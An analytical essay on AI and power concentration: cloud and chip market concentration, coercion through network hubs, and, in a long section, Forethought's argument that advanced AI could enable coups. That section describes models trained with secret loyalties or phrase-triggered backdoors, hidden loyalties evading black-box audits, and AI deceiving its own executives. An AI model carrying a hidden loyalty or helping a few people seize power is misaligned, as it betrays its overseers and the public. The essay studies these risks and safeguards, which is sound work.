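Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust could strengthen dominant firms by letting them absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. An AI developer with fixed bills and falling sales would need a buyer quickly, and the companies most able to pay would be those with profits from search, shopping or office software. American merger law might help them, since a buyer can argue that the failing company would otherwise have closed.

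Railroads are a good precedent for a bust leading to concentration. Many went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of America's railroad mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. In the internet boom, by contrast, telecoms companies laid so much fibre-optic cable that prices between New York and London fell by 96%. Several of the companies went bankrupt, but the low prices helped people starting online businesses. Princeton CITP's researchers doubt that an AI bust would spread its benefits so widely, although they think open-weight models might survive as a resource for newcomers. Fibre also stays useful for decades, while a newcomer who bought a bankrupt developer's chips would soon need better ones.

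Anthropic does not look likely to be among the first AI developers to fail or be taken over. Zuckerman cites its reported $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz notes that $72 billion of this was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Smaller developers without such reserves would be easier to take over.

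### How market power could buy political power

In 2017 the economist Luigi Zingales described a loop between economic and political power, which Akimitsu applies to the inputs of AI. In this loop, market power gives a firm the money to gain political influence and a reason to want it. The firm then uses its influence to protect its market power, which brings in money to gain more influence.

A dominant cloud company can have a much stronger incentive to lobby than any of its users. Suppose a proposed law would make the company treat all developers alike, costing it $2 billion a year and saving each of 100 million users $20 a year. Lobbying that lowered the law's chance of passing from 50% to 40% would be worth up to $200 million a year to the company. It would cost each user an average of $2 a year, which is hardly enough to justify writing to Congress. In a competitive market, no company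 would be earning that $2 billion, so none would have this reason to lobby.

The railroads are again the most common example. Their owners gave favours to politicians, bankers and businessmen whom they called friends, and created modern lobbying, according to an interview by the journalist Derek Thompson. Zuckerman says industrialists of that period formed alliances to charge monopoly prices and bribed politicians to ignore it. He expects AI companies to have a subtler form of influence too. As people come to rely on chatbots for information, a company could slant the answers in favour of its political and business allies. He gives no example of a company doing this.

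Wheeler (Brookings, 2026) argues that the large technology companies grew because the internet was open to newcomers, then built closed services on top of it, and now want to become "Big AI" by excluding others in the same way. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that whoever controls the infrastructure will determine whether established giants or new entrepreneurs build the applications that reshape medicine and education.

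Concern about this power extends beyond the left. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) suggested examining whether cloud companies' contracts with developers might require designs that restrict what the public can say. A company able to impose such designs would have political power even without any contact with politicians. Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, hard to replace and opaque, and its users have no effective way to appeal.

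The American elections of November 2026 tested the AI industry's political power. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring stricter safety rules did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the news outlet Transformer. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

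This is evidence against a simple version of the loop, in which money reliably wins elections, but weaker evidence against Zingales's version, because companies can also influence officials between elections on details that few voters follow. The railroads kept much of their influence for decades before reforms such as the secret ballot weakened it.

The content of any new law will be better evidence of the companies' political power than the election was. Ferguson has warned that hasty regulation could entrench the largest companies. If every developer of a frontier model had to pay for a $50 million safety audit, the expense would be negligible for Google, but a start-up with $100 million would have to spend half its money. The largest companies could therefore benefit even from a law they had opposed.

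## The case that suppliers and their governments can coerce those who depend on them

A supplier that coerces a customer wants the customer to stay and do as it asks, so it would rather not carry out its threat. This differs from foreclosure, in which a company wants to take a rival's customers. Political scientists studied how governments make coercive threats through banks and data cables well before AI services became important, and economists have since worked out how much those making the threats can extract.

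### How a hub becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate around hubs. Newcomers usually connect where most others already are, which makes that place more useful to the next arrival, and in time most of the traffic passes through it. Leaving is hard because a firm has to persuade its partners to leave too. Businesses build hubs to save money, and governments later find that the hubs under their authority give them power over foreigners. Farrell and Newman call the use of this power weaponised interdependence.

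One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that runs a system banks use to send one another payment instructions. European and American banks built SWIFT because they feared becoming dependent on a messaging system that the bank now called Citibank was developing in the 1970s. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions were sending 6.5 billion messages a year through it.

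The European Commission concluded in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to admit more kinds of institution. This protected outsiders from being excluded by SWIFT's owners, but it also brought in more users, which made SWIFT more useful to any government able to give it orders. A rule requiring cloud companies to serve all AI developers alike could have the same side effect.

A government can use its authority over a hub to cut off an adversary or punish it for using the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could observe every inmate. Britain had both advantages before the First World War. British planners could see where strategic goods were going because of London's role in trade, finance and insurance, and Britain's near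 monopoly of international communications allowed them to plan how to disrupt enemy economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

A government with authority over a hub can do little with it unless it has laws and agencies that can compel the company running it. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States had these for international payments but only some of them for the internet. Its National Security Agency gathered data on foreigners from American technology companies and from the places where undersea cables come ashore. But the government had no comparable means of ordering those companies to cut off a foreign country, and several administrations thought that an open internet served American interests better. SWIFT was based in the European Union, but the EU could direct it only when all member states agreed on sanctions.

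Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected less coercion from such networks because they thought that dependence usually runs both ways, that the world has several hubs, and that imbalances shrink as new connections form. The oil market fits their view, since buyers can turn to many sellers and no one controls a central point. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) cites an older counterargument from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1945 that trade can benefit both sides without benefiting them equally. Hirschman devised a concentration index to measure the power of nations, and competition authorities now apply it to firms.

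### Cloud accounts and AI models as hubs

A large cloud company has much in common with SWIFT. Thousands of organisations depend on it, most would find it hard to leave, and it can suspend an account within minutes. It also learns a good deal about its customers. The FTC found that at least one cloud company could see an AI developer's weekly revenue trends.

The company that runs an AI model may learn more than the owner of a cable that carries messages to it. Encryption can hide a message's content from the cable owner, but a model normally needs the unencrypted text of a question to answer it. A ministry that asks a chatbot to shorten its negotiating plan has sent the plan to the provider's computers. Whether anyone reads it depends on the contract, how long the provider keeps the text, and the law of the provider's home country.

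The two effects can conflict. A government that orders a provider to close a ministry's account also stops learning what the ministry is working on, so it may be less likely to close accounts that give it useful intelligence. Neither effect applies when a customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

Farrell and Newman write about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea to cover any actor, including a company, that can exploit a favourable position in a network. A cloud company can decide by itself to close an account, within the limits of its contracts. A government first needs legal power over the company, but it can then give the same order to every company under that power. A customer that has spread its work over three American clouds could therefore lose all three on the same day.

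### How much a threat can extract

In the earlier example of a clinic, the most that its cloud provider could extract was the difference between what the clinic earned with the service and what it would earn without it. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues build a model of the world economy around this limit. A dominant country, which they call a hegemon, threatens to cut a foreign firm off from every input that it controls. In return for continued supply it can demand money, a change in the firm's behaviour, or both. Write T for the payment, V(a) for what the firm earns if it keeps the inputs and changes its behaviour as demanded, and V′ for what it would earn after a cut-off. The firm complies if

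V(a) − T ≥ V′

A translation company might earn 100 a year using an American AI model and 60 using the best alternative, a French one. The American provider could take up to 40. If it also told the company to stop testing the French model, and this cost the company 10 a year, the provider could take only 30. But the company's staff would gradually forget how to work with the French model. Once the company could earn only 35 with that model, the provider could take 55 (100 − 10 − 35).

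A hegemon may care more about a target's alternatives than about its money. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon gains from anything that makes the inputs it supplies more valuable or the target's alternatives worse, and selling at low prices can do both. They suggest that a country like China may subsidise its exports partly because low prices discourage other countries from building their own industries. A cheap cloud service could likewise be a sign of its provider's growing coercive power, but it could equally be a sign of competition.

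In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton and colleagues trace a hegemon's power to its ability to combine threats, so that a target loses several relationships if it breaks one agreement. Such threats can make the target better off. Suppose a cloud company won't give a young AI developer compute on credit because it doubts the developer will pay. If the cloud company also sells the developer's model to its business customers, a default would cost the developer those sales too, which makes the loan safe enough for the cloud company to offer. The developer gains, and will accept some unwelcome conditions to keep the arrangement. Clayton and colleagues see the same logic in China's Belt and Road Initiative, which ties loans to trade. Borrowing countries can get more credit, and China can ask for political concessions.

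A demand can also be worth much more to the hegemon than it costs the target. When the United States pressed European firms to stop using telecoms equipment made by China's Huawei, each firm considered only its own costs. But such equipment becomes less useful to everyone as fewer people adopt it, so every European refusal made Huawei's equipment less attractive in countries that the United States could not pressure directly.

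### Why power grows faster than market share

Take a buyer that divides its spending on an input among several suppliers, with a constant elasticity of substitution s between them, greater than 1. Economists summarise what the input costs this buyer in a price index:

P = (a₁p₁^(1 − s) + … + aₙpₙ^(1 − s))^(1/(1 − s))

Here pᵢ is the price charged by supplier i, and aᵢ reflects how useful its product is to the buyer. Supplier i's share of the buyer's spending, w, equals its own term divided by the whole sum in the brackets. When the supplier disappears, so does its term, and the sum shrinks to 1 − w times its former size. The cost of the input is therefore multiplied by

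(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

| Share of spending lost | Cost multiplied by (s = 3) | Cost multiplied by (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10 | 3.2 |

The damage depends on how much supply the buyer has left. When a supplier's share grows from 90% to 99%, the rest of the market shrinks from 10% to 1%. With an elasticity of 3, this raises the multiplier from about 3 to 10. With an elasticity of 5, which means replacement is easier, it raises the multiplier from less than 2 to about 3.

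The formula also shows why a government can be much more powerful than any company under its authority. Suppose a country buys 35% of its cloud services from one American company, 30% from a second, 25% from a third and the remaining 10% from a local firm. With an elasticity of 3, losing any one of the American companies would raise its cloud costs by between 15 and 24%. Losing all three would more than triple those costs. Akimitsu's concentration index for cloud services is a modest 1,410, but it counts the companies separately and so reflects little of this danger.

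Clayton and colleagues use the same multiplier, but their w is the hegemon's share of the target's imports of an input, because the target may also have suppliers at home. If m is the imported share of spending on the input and h is the elasticity between imported and home-made versions, the multiplier becomes

(1 − m + m(1 − w)^((h − 1)/(s − 1)))^(−1/(h − 1))

Clayton and colleagues set h at half of s, reasoning that home products replace foreign ones less easily than foreign ones replace each other. With s at 3 and h at 1.5, losing a hegemon that supplies 90% of imports multiplies costs by 3.2 if the country imports all of the input, and by 1.6 if it makes half of it at home.

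They estimate the power of the United States and China from 2019 trade data, using an elasticity of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. By the simple formula, losing 90% of imported goods would multiply the cost of the import basket by about 1.6, while losing 90% of imported financial services would multiply it by about 19. In these estimates, finance is therefore an important source of American power, especially when allies join in, even though most countries spend little on it. Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufactured goods. The estimates do not cover AI services separately, so they do not establish whether compute is as hard to replace as a payment system or as easy to replace as an average manufactured good.

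The formula assumes that the buyer can purchase as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at today's prices, a weakness that matters for AI. Clayton and colleagues justify this by considering small economies over the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases. A small country's banks might well find another payment service on those terms. But a cloud company with a tenth of the market could not take on everyone else's customers if its data centres were already full. The multipliers in the table are probably too low for a sudden cut-off that affects many customers at once.

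### What a second supplier is worth

A higher cost for one input matters more to a firm that spends heavily on it. In a simplified version of Clayton and colleagues' model, the loss of profit, measured in logarithms, is

β/(1 − β) × Ω × ln(multiplier)

where Ω is the input's share of the firm's spending and β describes how output responds when the firm uses more of everything. They set β at 0.8, which makes the first factor 4. A firm that spent 5% of its budget on cloud services, with an elasticity of 3, would then lose 26% of its profit if a supplier with a 95% share cut it off. If the supplier's share were 85%, it would lose 17%. The same ten-point shift from 50% to 40% would reduce the loss only from 7% to 5%.

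Clayton and colleagues conclude that even a modest alternative source can remove much of a hegemon's power. They write that a target has almost no options when the hegemon controls 95% of an input, but meaningful ones at 85%. The example supports a more cautious conclusion, because the supplier keeps about two-thirds of its leverage when its share falls from 95% to 85%. But the firm must either obey a demand or refuse it, so losing a third of that leverage can change the outcome. If obeying would reduce the firm's profit by a fifth, it would obey a supplier that provides 95% of the input and refuse one that provides 85%.

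The new supplier gains much less power than the old one loses. With an elasticity of 3, losing a supplier that has a tenth of the market raises costs by only 5%. A country that moves some work from American to Chinese models may therefore escape most American pressure on that work without exposing itself to much Chinese pressure, as long as Chinese suppliers remain far from dominant.

Alternative sources are easier to build in some layers than in others. Akimitsu finds that, for minerals with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than the refining. Gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, so a second supplier would need to build processing plants rather than find new deposits.

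### Why threats drive customers away

A hegemon that always takes as much as it can gives its targets a strong reason to leave. Suppose a country gets a benefit of 100 a year from a foreign payment system and would get 60 from its own. The hegemon takes 40, which leaves the country with the same 60 it would get from its own system. If wider domestic use would raise the value of the country's own system to 65, the country does better by banning the foreign one, and the hegemon gets nothing. If the hegemon had committed to taking no more than 20, the country would have kept 80 and stayed.

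In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every country leaves a large shared system for a small one of its own. This leaves all of them poorer than if nobody had been able to make threats. One country's departure can also lead others to leave, since a payment system becomes less valuable as it loses users. Clayton and colleagues regard complete separation as an extreme outcome, but expect a tendency towards it in more complex versions of the model. They interpret international bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as a way for a hegemon to promise restraint and keep its customers.

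A cloud company could similarly guarantee its customers a year's notice before closing their accounts, but a government order might still override the contract.

Russia is the main example of a target that prepared for coercion. After it invaded Crimea in 2014, Western governments threatened to cut it off from SWIFT, and Russia developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Russia also kept earning money from oil and gas, so its new payment systems are not the whole explanation. Similarly, company statements indicate that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing their own research and development.

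For a country that depends on one hegemon, the most convenient fallback is often the rival hegemon. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows why each hegemon may therefore try to weaken the other's products, even at a cost to its own exporters. A country has less to fear from losing American AI if Chinese AI is nearly as good, so an American government might give up profitable chip sales to keep Chinese AI worse. In the paper's model, this benefits a hegemon when the two hegemons' products are close substitutes, but each does better by trading with the other when their products serve different needs. Countries that buy from both can benefit from the rivalry, because whatever one hegemon offers to attract them gives them a better alternative to the other.

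It can still make sense for a country to use up leverage it won't regain if it gains something permanent in return. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post by Farrell in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes American chip policy as a bet of this kind. Some officials believed that artificial general intelligence was near, and that the first country to reach it might gain a lead so large that losing its hold over China's chip supply would hardly matter. Farrell doubted that it was near, though the progress of AI since then has weakened this objection. Farrell also suspected that governments would find future technologies much harder to control than these officials supposed. That objection stands even if general intelligence arrives soon, because China might still reach it a little later by another route.

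### When coercion should succeed

The theories suggest six conditions for successful coercion, each of which one can check in an actual case.

| Condition | What to look for |
|---|---|
| High share | The target gets most of the input from one supplier, or from several that must obey the same government |
| Slow replacement | The target needs longer to switch than it can afford to go without |
| Ability to exclude | The supplier can stop the service, and the target cannot get it back through a reseller or run its own copy |
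| Clear demand | The target knows what it has to do, and is able to do it |
| Bearable cost to the sender | Lost sales, retaliation and departing customers cost the sender less than the concession is worth |
| Credible promise to stop | The sender has kept earlier promises, or a contract, court or treaty holds it to this one |

The promise matters as much as the threat. Let p be the chance that the supplier cuts off a target that refuses, and q the chance that it goes on supplying a target that complies. A target that weighs outcomes by their probability will give up at most

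(p + q − 1) × (V − V′)

The clinic earned 100 a month with its cloud service and 20 without it, so the service was worth 80 a month. Suppose the clinic sees a 90% chance that the provider will cut it off if it refuses a demand (p), and a 90% chance that the provider will keep the service running if it complies (q). The provider can then extract up to 64 a month. If q falls to 50%, the limit falls to 32. If p is also 50%, the clinic is equally likely to lose the service whatever it does, and has no reason to concede anything. A vague demand also weakens the provider's leverage, because the clinic cannot tell whether the provider will accept what it has done as compliance.

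Those who cut off a customer also suffer losses, which are easy to underestimate. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon loses nothing by cutting off one small firm. This is nearly true of a cloud company with other customers waiting for its machines, but far from true when the target is a large country or when other customers react by looking for a second supplier. A government that orders a cut-off may also get the concession while the company loses the sales and its reputation as a reliable supplier, which gives the company reason to lobby against the order or carry it out slowly.

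The target can also retaliate if it has a chokepoint of its own. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, also by Farrell and Newman, argues that the United States was long alone in using such weapons but now faces other powers that have them. China's control of rare earths, for example, led the American government to moderate some of its threats.

These conditions are hard to check against known cases. Clayton and colleagues point out that the most powerful threats are never carried out, because the targets comply, so a list of publicly known cut-offs will contain too many threats that failed and too few that worked. They try to get around this by using language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for threats that nobody carried out. Western firms mostly reported that they had complied with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China.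 But executives may prefer not to tell shareholders about a humiliating concession, so the search may still miss some threats that worked.

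## The case that advanced AI could let a few people seize lasting power

Rulers and company heads have always depended on other people's cooperation. A government that wants to cut off a foreign customer, for example, needs officials to draft the order and engineers to carry it out, and any of them might refuse, stall or call a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, allowing a small group or even one person to take over a country, including an established democracy. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar also considers slower ways a handful of people might end up making all the important decisions about the future.

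### Why plotters need other people

In a military coup, officers seize power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a leader who took office legally removes the limits on that office one by one. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

A military coup can succeed with very few soldiers. In 1967, sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson explains such cases with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own comrades, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers side with them and the coup succeeds. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one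 another to defend the constitution, which makes a coup very hard to start.

A robot soldier would obey whatever its designers built it to obey. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed during a constitutional crisis if 10% of an automated army followed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing. Replacing civil servants with AI would also remove people who might leak a plan or refuse an illegal order, and replacing other workers would make strikes useless.

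The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Forethought estimates that if such AI needed no more computation than a human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. These copies would then take the place of staff, and whoever allocated the computing power would direct most of the workforce.

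### The three risk factors

Forethought's first risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Suppose a country at risk of war hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the president insists that they follow the commander-in-chief. The designers tell the robots to obey both the law and the president, but don't settle what happens when the two conflict. The president can do this openly, presenting the arrangement as the normal chain of command. Whoever controls the software updates decides whose orders the robots follow, and an officer who objects cannot install a different AI on machines that the government controls.

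AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its owner while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought worries most about company leaders. An executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would then pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Few people can afford the compute to train a frontier model, so few could plant a loyalty during its development. Customers who use the model through a programming interface would be unlikely to find the loyalty, because they cannot inspect the model's parameters or training data.

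The third risk factor, exclusive access, depends most directly on compute. Rising costs, automated research or a government decision to merge AI projects could reduce the number of leading developers. Within each developer, AI could replace the researchers who now need access to the best models. The remaining executives could then assign millions of copies of the best model to their own project, while outsiders used an older, more restricted one.

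Each of these makes the others easier to achieve. A president with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it how to keep the legislature from blocking machines loyal to the president. An executive with the best AI for research could build AI systems with secret loyalties that weaker AI would fail to detect.

### Three routes to lasting power

Hadshar's profile describes three routes by which a few people could gain control. One is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution, as in the coups above. She treats this as a step towards extreme concentration, because someone who took over one government would still not control the rest of the world.

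A few people could also gain power through the economy. Pay for human work makes up about half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, and a company whose AI did much of that work could collect a large part of that money. A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers would also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. Political scientists have seen this happen in countries that depend on oil revenue, and call it the resource curse.

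In the extreme case, one company or country would outgrow everyone else. If its output is now R₀ times that of the rest of the world, and it grows at a yearly rate g while the rest grows at r, it reaches a ratio of R₁ after

t = ln(R₁/R₀) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + r))

years. A company with 1% of world output that grew by 30% a year, against 5% for everyone else, would have half of world output after about 21 years and 99% after about 43. No company has even 1% today. The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading for decades and give up much of the gain from trade, which makes this outcome much less likely than the formula suggests. But *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* points out that a developer could let everyone use its AI and still keep almost all of the economic benefit. Giving more people access therefore wouldn't necessarily block this route.

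The last route is distorted public information, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference. People might rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, or AI might change society too fast for anyone without the best models to follow. Davidson says Elon Musk has altered the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok so that it promotes political views Musk likes, and sees this as an early sign of the problem. Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough by itself. But in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she argues that gradual changes like these deserve attention alongside deliberate coups.

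She expects such power to last, partly because AI could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing authority to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of taking it back, and that anyone who predicts this has to explain how each one would fail.

### What already exists

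Parts of the argument describe the present. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a 2025 survey cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance. AI can also find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, which is one reason developers now need AI to find and repair them in time, according to Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026).

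Hidden loyalties in AI models so far exist only in simple forms. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that people can already train a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. They judged that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, but might acquire them soon.

Armies of robots and governments staffed mainly by AI are still forecasts. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters who saw a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030, and one such weapon would fall far short of an automated army. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says that today's systems could probably do much of the surveillance and online censorship that a leader would want while weakening a democracy.

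### Where the 10% comes from

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He gave the same figure on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution for the next 30 years, compared with about 2% if existing political trends continued without AI.

Davidson thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that little will restrain their leaders or the government, and that some leaders will use AI to increase their influence. He is less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty before others had put checks in place, or that the plan would work, and he suggests about a 40% chance for each. Multiplied together, these give 16%, so the steps he considers likely would need a combined probability of about 60% to bring the total down to 10%. If the two uncertain steps had a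 30% chance each, the total would fall below 6%, and at 60% each it would exceed 22%. Davidson also wondered whether his figure should be higher, because a president could take a different route from a company.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post linked from Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes involving a company leader alone account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. Most of the risk involves a head of government, for instance one who allies with a leading AI company.

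Both estimates are guesses, and they concern different events. They are most useful for showing which step of the argument people disagree about. For example, someone who accepts every other step but thinks an army would never deploy machines without safeguards against a coup should give a much lower estimate.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

No developer has a large lead today. Cotra describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as within a few months of one another. Davidson agrees that this makes a company coup harder, because the leaders of several companies would have to conspire. But if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. Whether that was enough to seize power would depend on what the leading developer could do before its rivals caught up. Competition also offers less protection against a president, who might demand loyal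 AI systems from every company subject to American law.

Institutions may also adapt, since voters, courts, journalists, officials and most powerful people would lose from a coup. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. But the paper is about AI that rebels against its owners, so its objection is weaker when the person seizing power is a president, who already commands the army.

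Davidson himself lists serious obstacles for a company. Its general model would not control every drone directly, so it would have to design hundreds of specialised military systems that all obeyed the plotters, while contractors and security officers checked its work. If anyone kept a copy of the model, an investigator with a better test might discover the hidden loyalty five years later. Executives might also worry that an AI able to deceive everyone else for them was deceiving them too.

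Davidson's reply is mainly about speed. He expects the danger to appear and be resolved within about four years, perhaps with no election in between. His argument therefore depends heavily on AI taking over AI research and then improving very quickly. If progress stayed gradual, legislators and armies would have time to notice a problem and respond.

The remaining objection is that concentration might prevent worse harms. A developer without competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety, and one well-guarded group with an AI that could design biological weapons might be less dangerous than thousands of groups with the same AI. Hadshar accepts these benefits but warns that rivals might take reckless risks to become the only developer. She adds that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same dangers.

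### Who should have access

Forethought wants more people to have access to powerful AI, but not always the public. It recommends different groups for different abilities:

| What the AI can do | Who should be able to use it or oversee its use |
|---|---|
| Plan strategy | Usually the public; otherwise the developer's staff and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Do AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
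| Find and exploit software flaws | People who protect critical systems first, others later |
| Design weapons | A small number of users, overseen by several government bodies |

People who favour tighter control object that nobody can recall a model once its parameters have spread, so before a release could be safe, society would need a defence against every weapon the model could help design. Someone would also need the power to stop others from building such a model.

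This is a strong argument against publishing the parameters of a dangerous model, but a much weaker one against giving ten overseers monitored accounts, which the developer can close. To see why, suppose each person or body with access has a 30% chance of failing to resist a coup and a 1% chance of letting the capability leak. If these chances are independent and n people or bodies have access, the probability that all of them fail to resist is 0.3ⁿ, and the probability that at least one lets the capability leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

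| Holders | Chance that none resists | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 63% |

The first few holders provide most of the protection, while the chance of a leak keeps rising as more are added. Based on these invented numbers, the safest arrangement for a dangerous capability may be to have a handful of overseers. Another option is to let nobody use it, but Forethought notes that the safeguards would then have to be unbreakable, because the first person to get around them would have exclusive access.

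The calculation assumes that the overseers act independently. If there were a 10% chance that one president could dismiss or intimidate them all, the chance that none of them resisted would stay above 10%, no matter how many overseers there were. This is why Forethought wants them to come from different parties, branches of government and outside organisations. Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries could run AI themselves.

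An overseer who can use an AI model only through an account with its developer has much less power than the developer. The developer could close the account, and a parliamentary committee running a few copies of the model could hardly keep up with a company running millions. Overseers with their own computing power and their own copy of the model would be more independent, but the model could then be stolen from them too. Staged access, in which selected organisations get a new model before the public does, also leaves overseers dependent on the developer if it alone chooses those organisations.

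### Several suppliers, audits and rules

Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, so that one compromised supplier could not control the whole army. This safeguard fails if all the providers use the same developer's AI to design their products, so governments also have to check which models their suppliers use.

If two developers were independent, each could examine the other's models for secret loyalties. Davidson imagines a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. But a fault in either system, or an enemy attack on it, could disable the robot in battle, so an army might resist the idea for reasons unrelated to politics.

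A merged national project would make this mutual checking impossible, and its own staff might be the only people skilled enough to inspect its models. Davidson still thinks a carefully designed project could be safer than the present situation, in which few rules restrain companies or the president, but he would prefer several regulated projects. Hadshar warns that any such reform could make a coup by government officials easier if it strengthens government oversight of companies.

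Auditors need access to more than a model's answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that testing small models from the outside mostly missed a narrow hidden loyalty, while checking the training data revealed it. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the inside of the model. It also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would expose later tampering but not a loyalty added during training.

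Companies have promised some of this access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that independent auditors would get permanent access equal to that of employees, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams. Later that month, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive the results or punish anyone. Audits controlled by a board are a poor safeguard against a chief executive who dominates it.

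Rules on use would require AI to obey the law, refuse to help plant secret loyalties, and never let one person command enough weapons for a coup. Contracts could impose similar limits on governments, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how fiercely a government may resist them. A rule to obey the law is also hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about what the law requires. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, Davidson conceded that AI that enforced the law too rigidly might prevent worthwhile changes.

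People who want to share access to advanced AI still have to show that overseers could recognise a plot and stop it in time, and that these overseers could keep dangerous capabilities secret. Those who want to restrict access have to show who could stop the few people who still have it from abusing their position. They also have to explain why even a small group of independent overseers should not have access, since the danger of releasing a model to everyone does not justify leaving it with one company or one president.

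## How concentrated computing power is, and how quickly it can be replaced

Outsiders can estimate fairly well how concentrated compute is, because companies publish their chip sales and large data centres are hard to hide. Many of the best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that works from company accounts, customs records and analysts' estimates. It usually measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 processor at 8-bit arithmetic counts as two. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

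### Chips, packaging and memory

Nvidia's chips provided more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Other estimates are higher because they count something narrower. Akimitsu reports analysts' estimates that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips specialised for AI. Korinek and Vipra cited 98%, but only for graphics processors, which excludes Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, chips that do similar work. The 66% figure is the best guide to how much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia's chips. But it overstates how much choice a university has when buying chips, because Google has used most of its TPUs in its own data centres.

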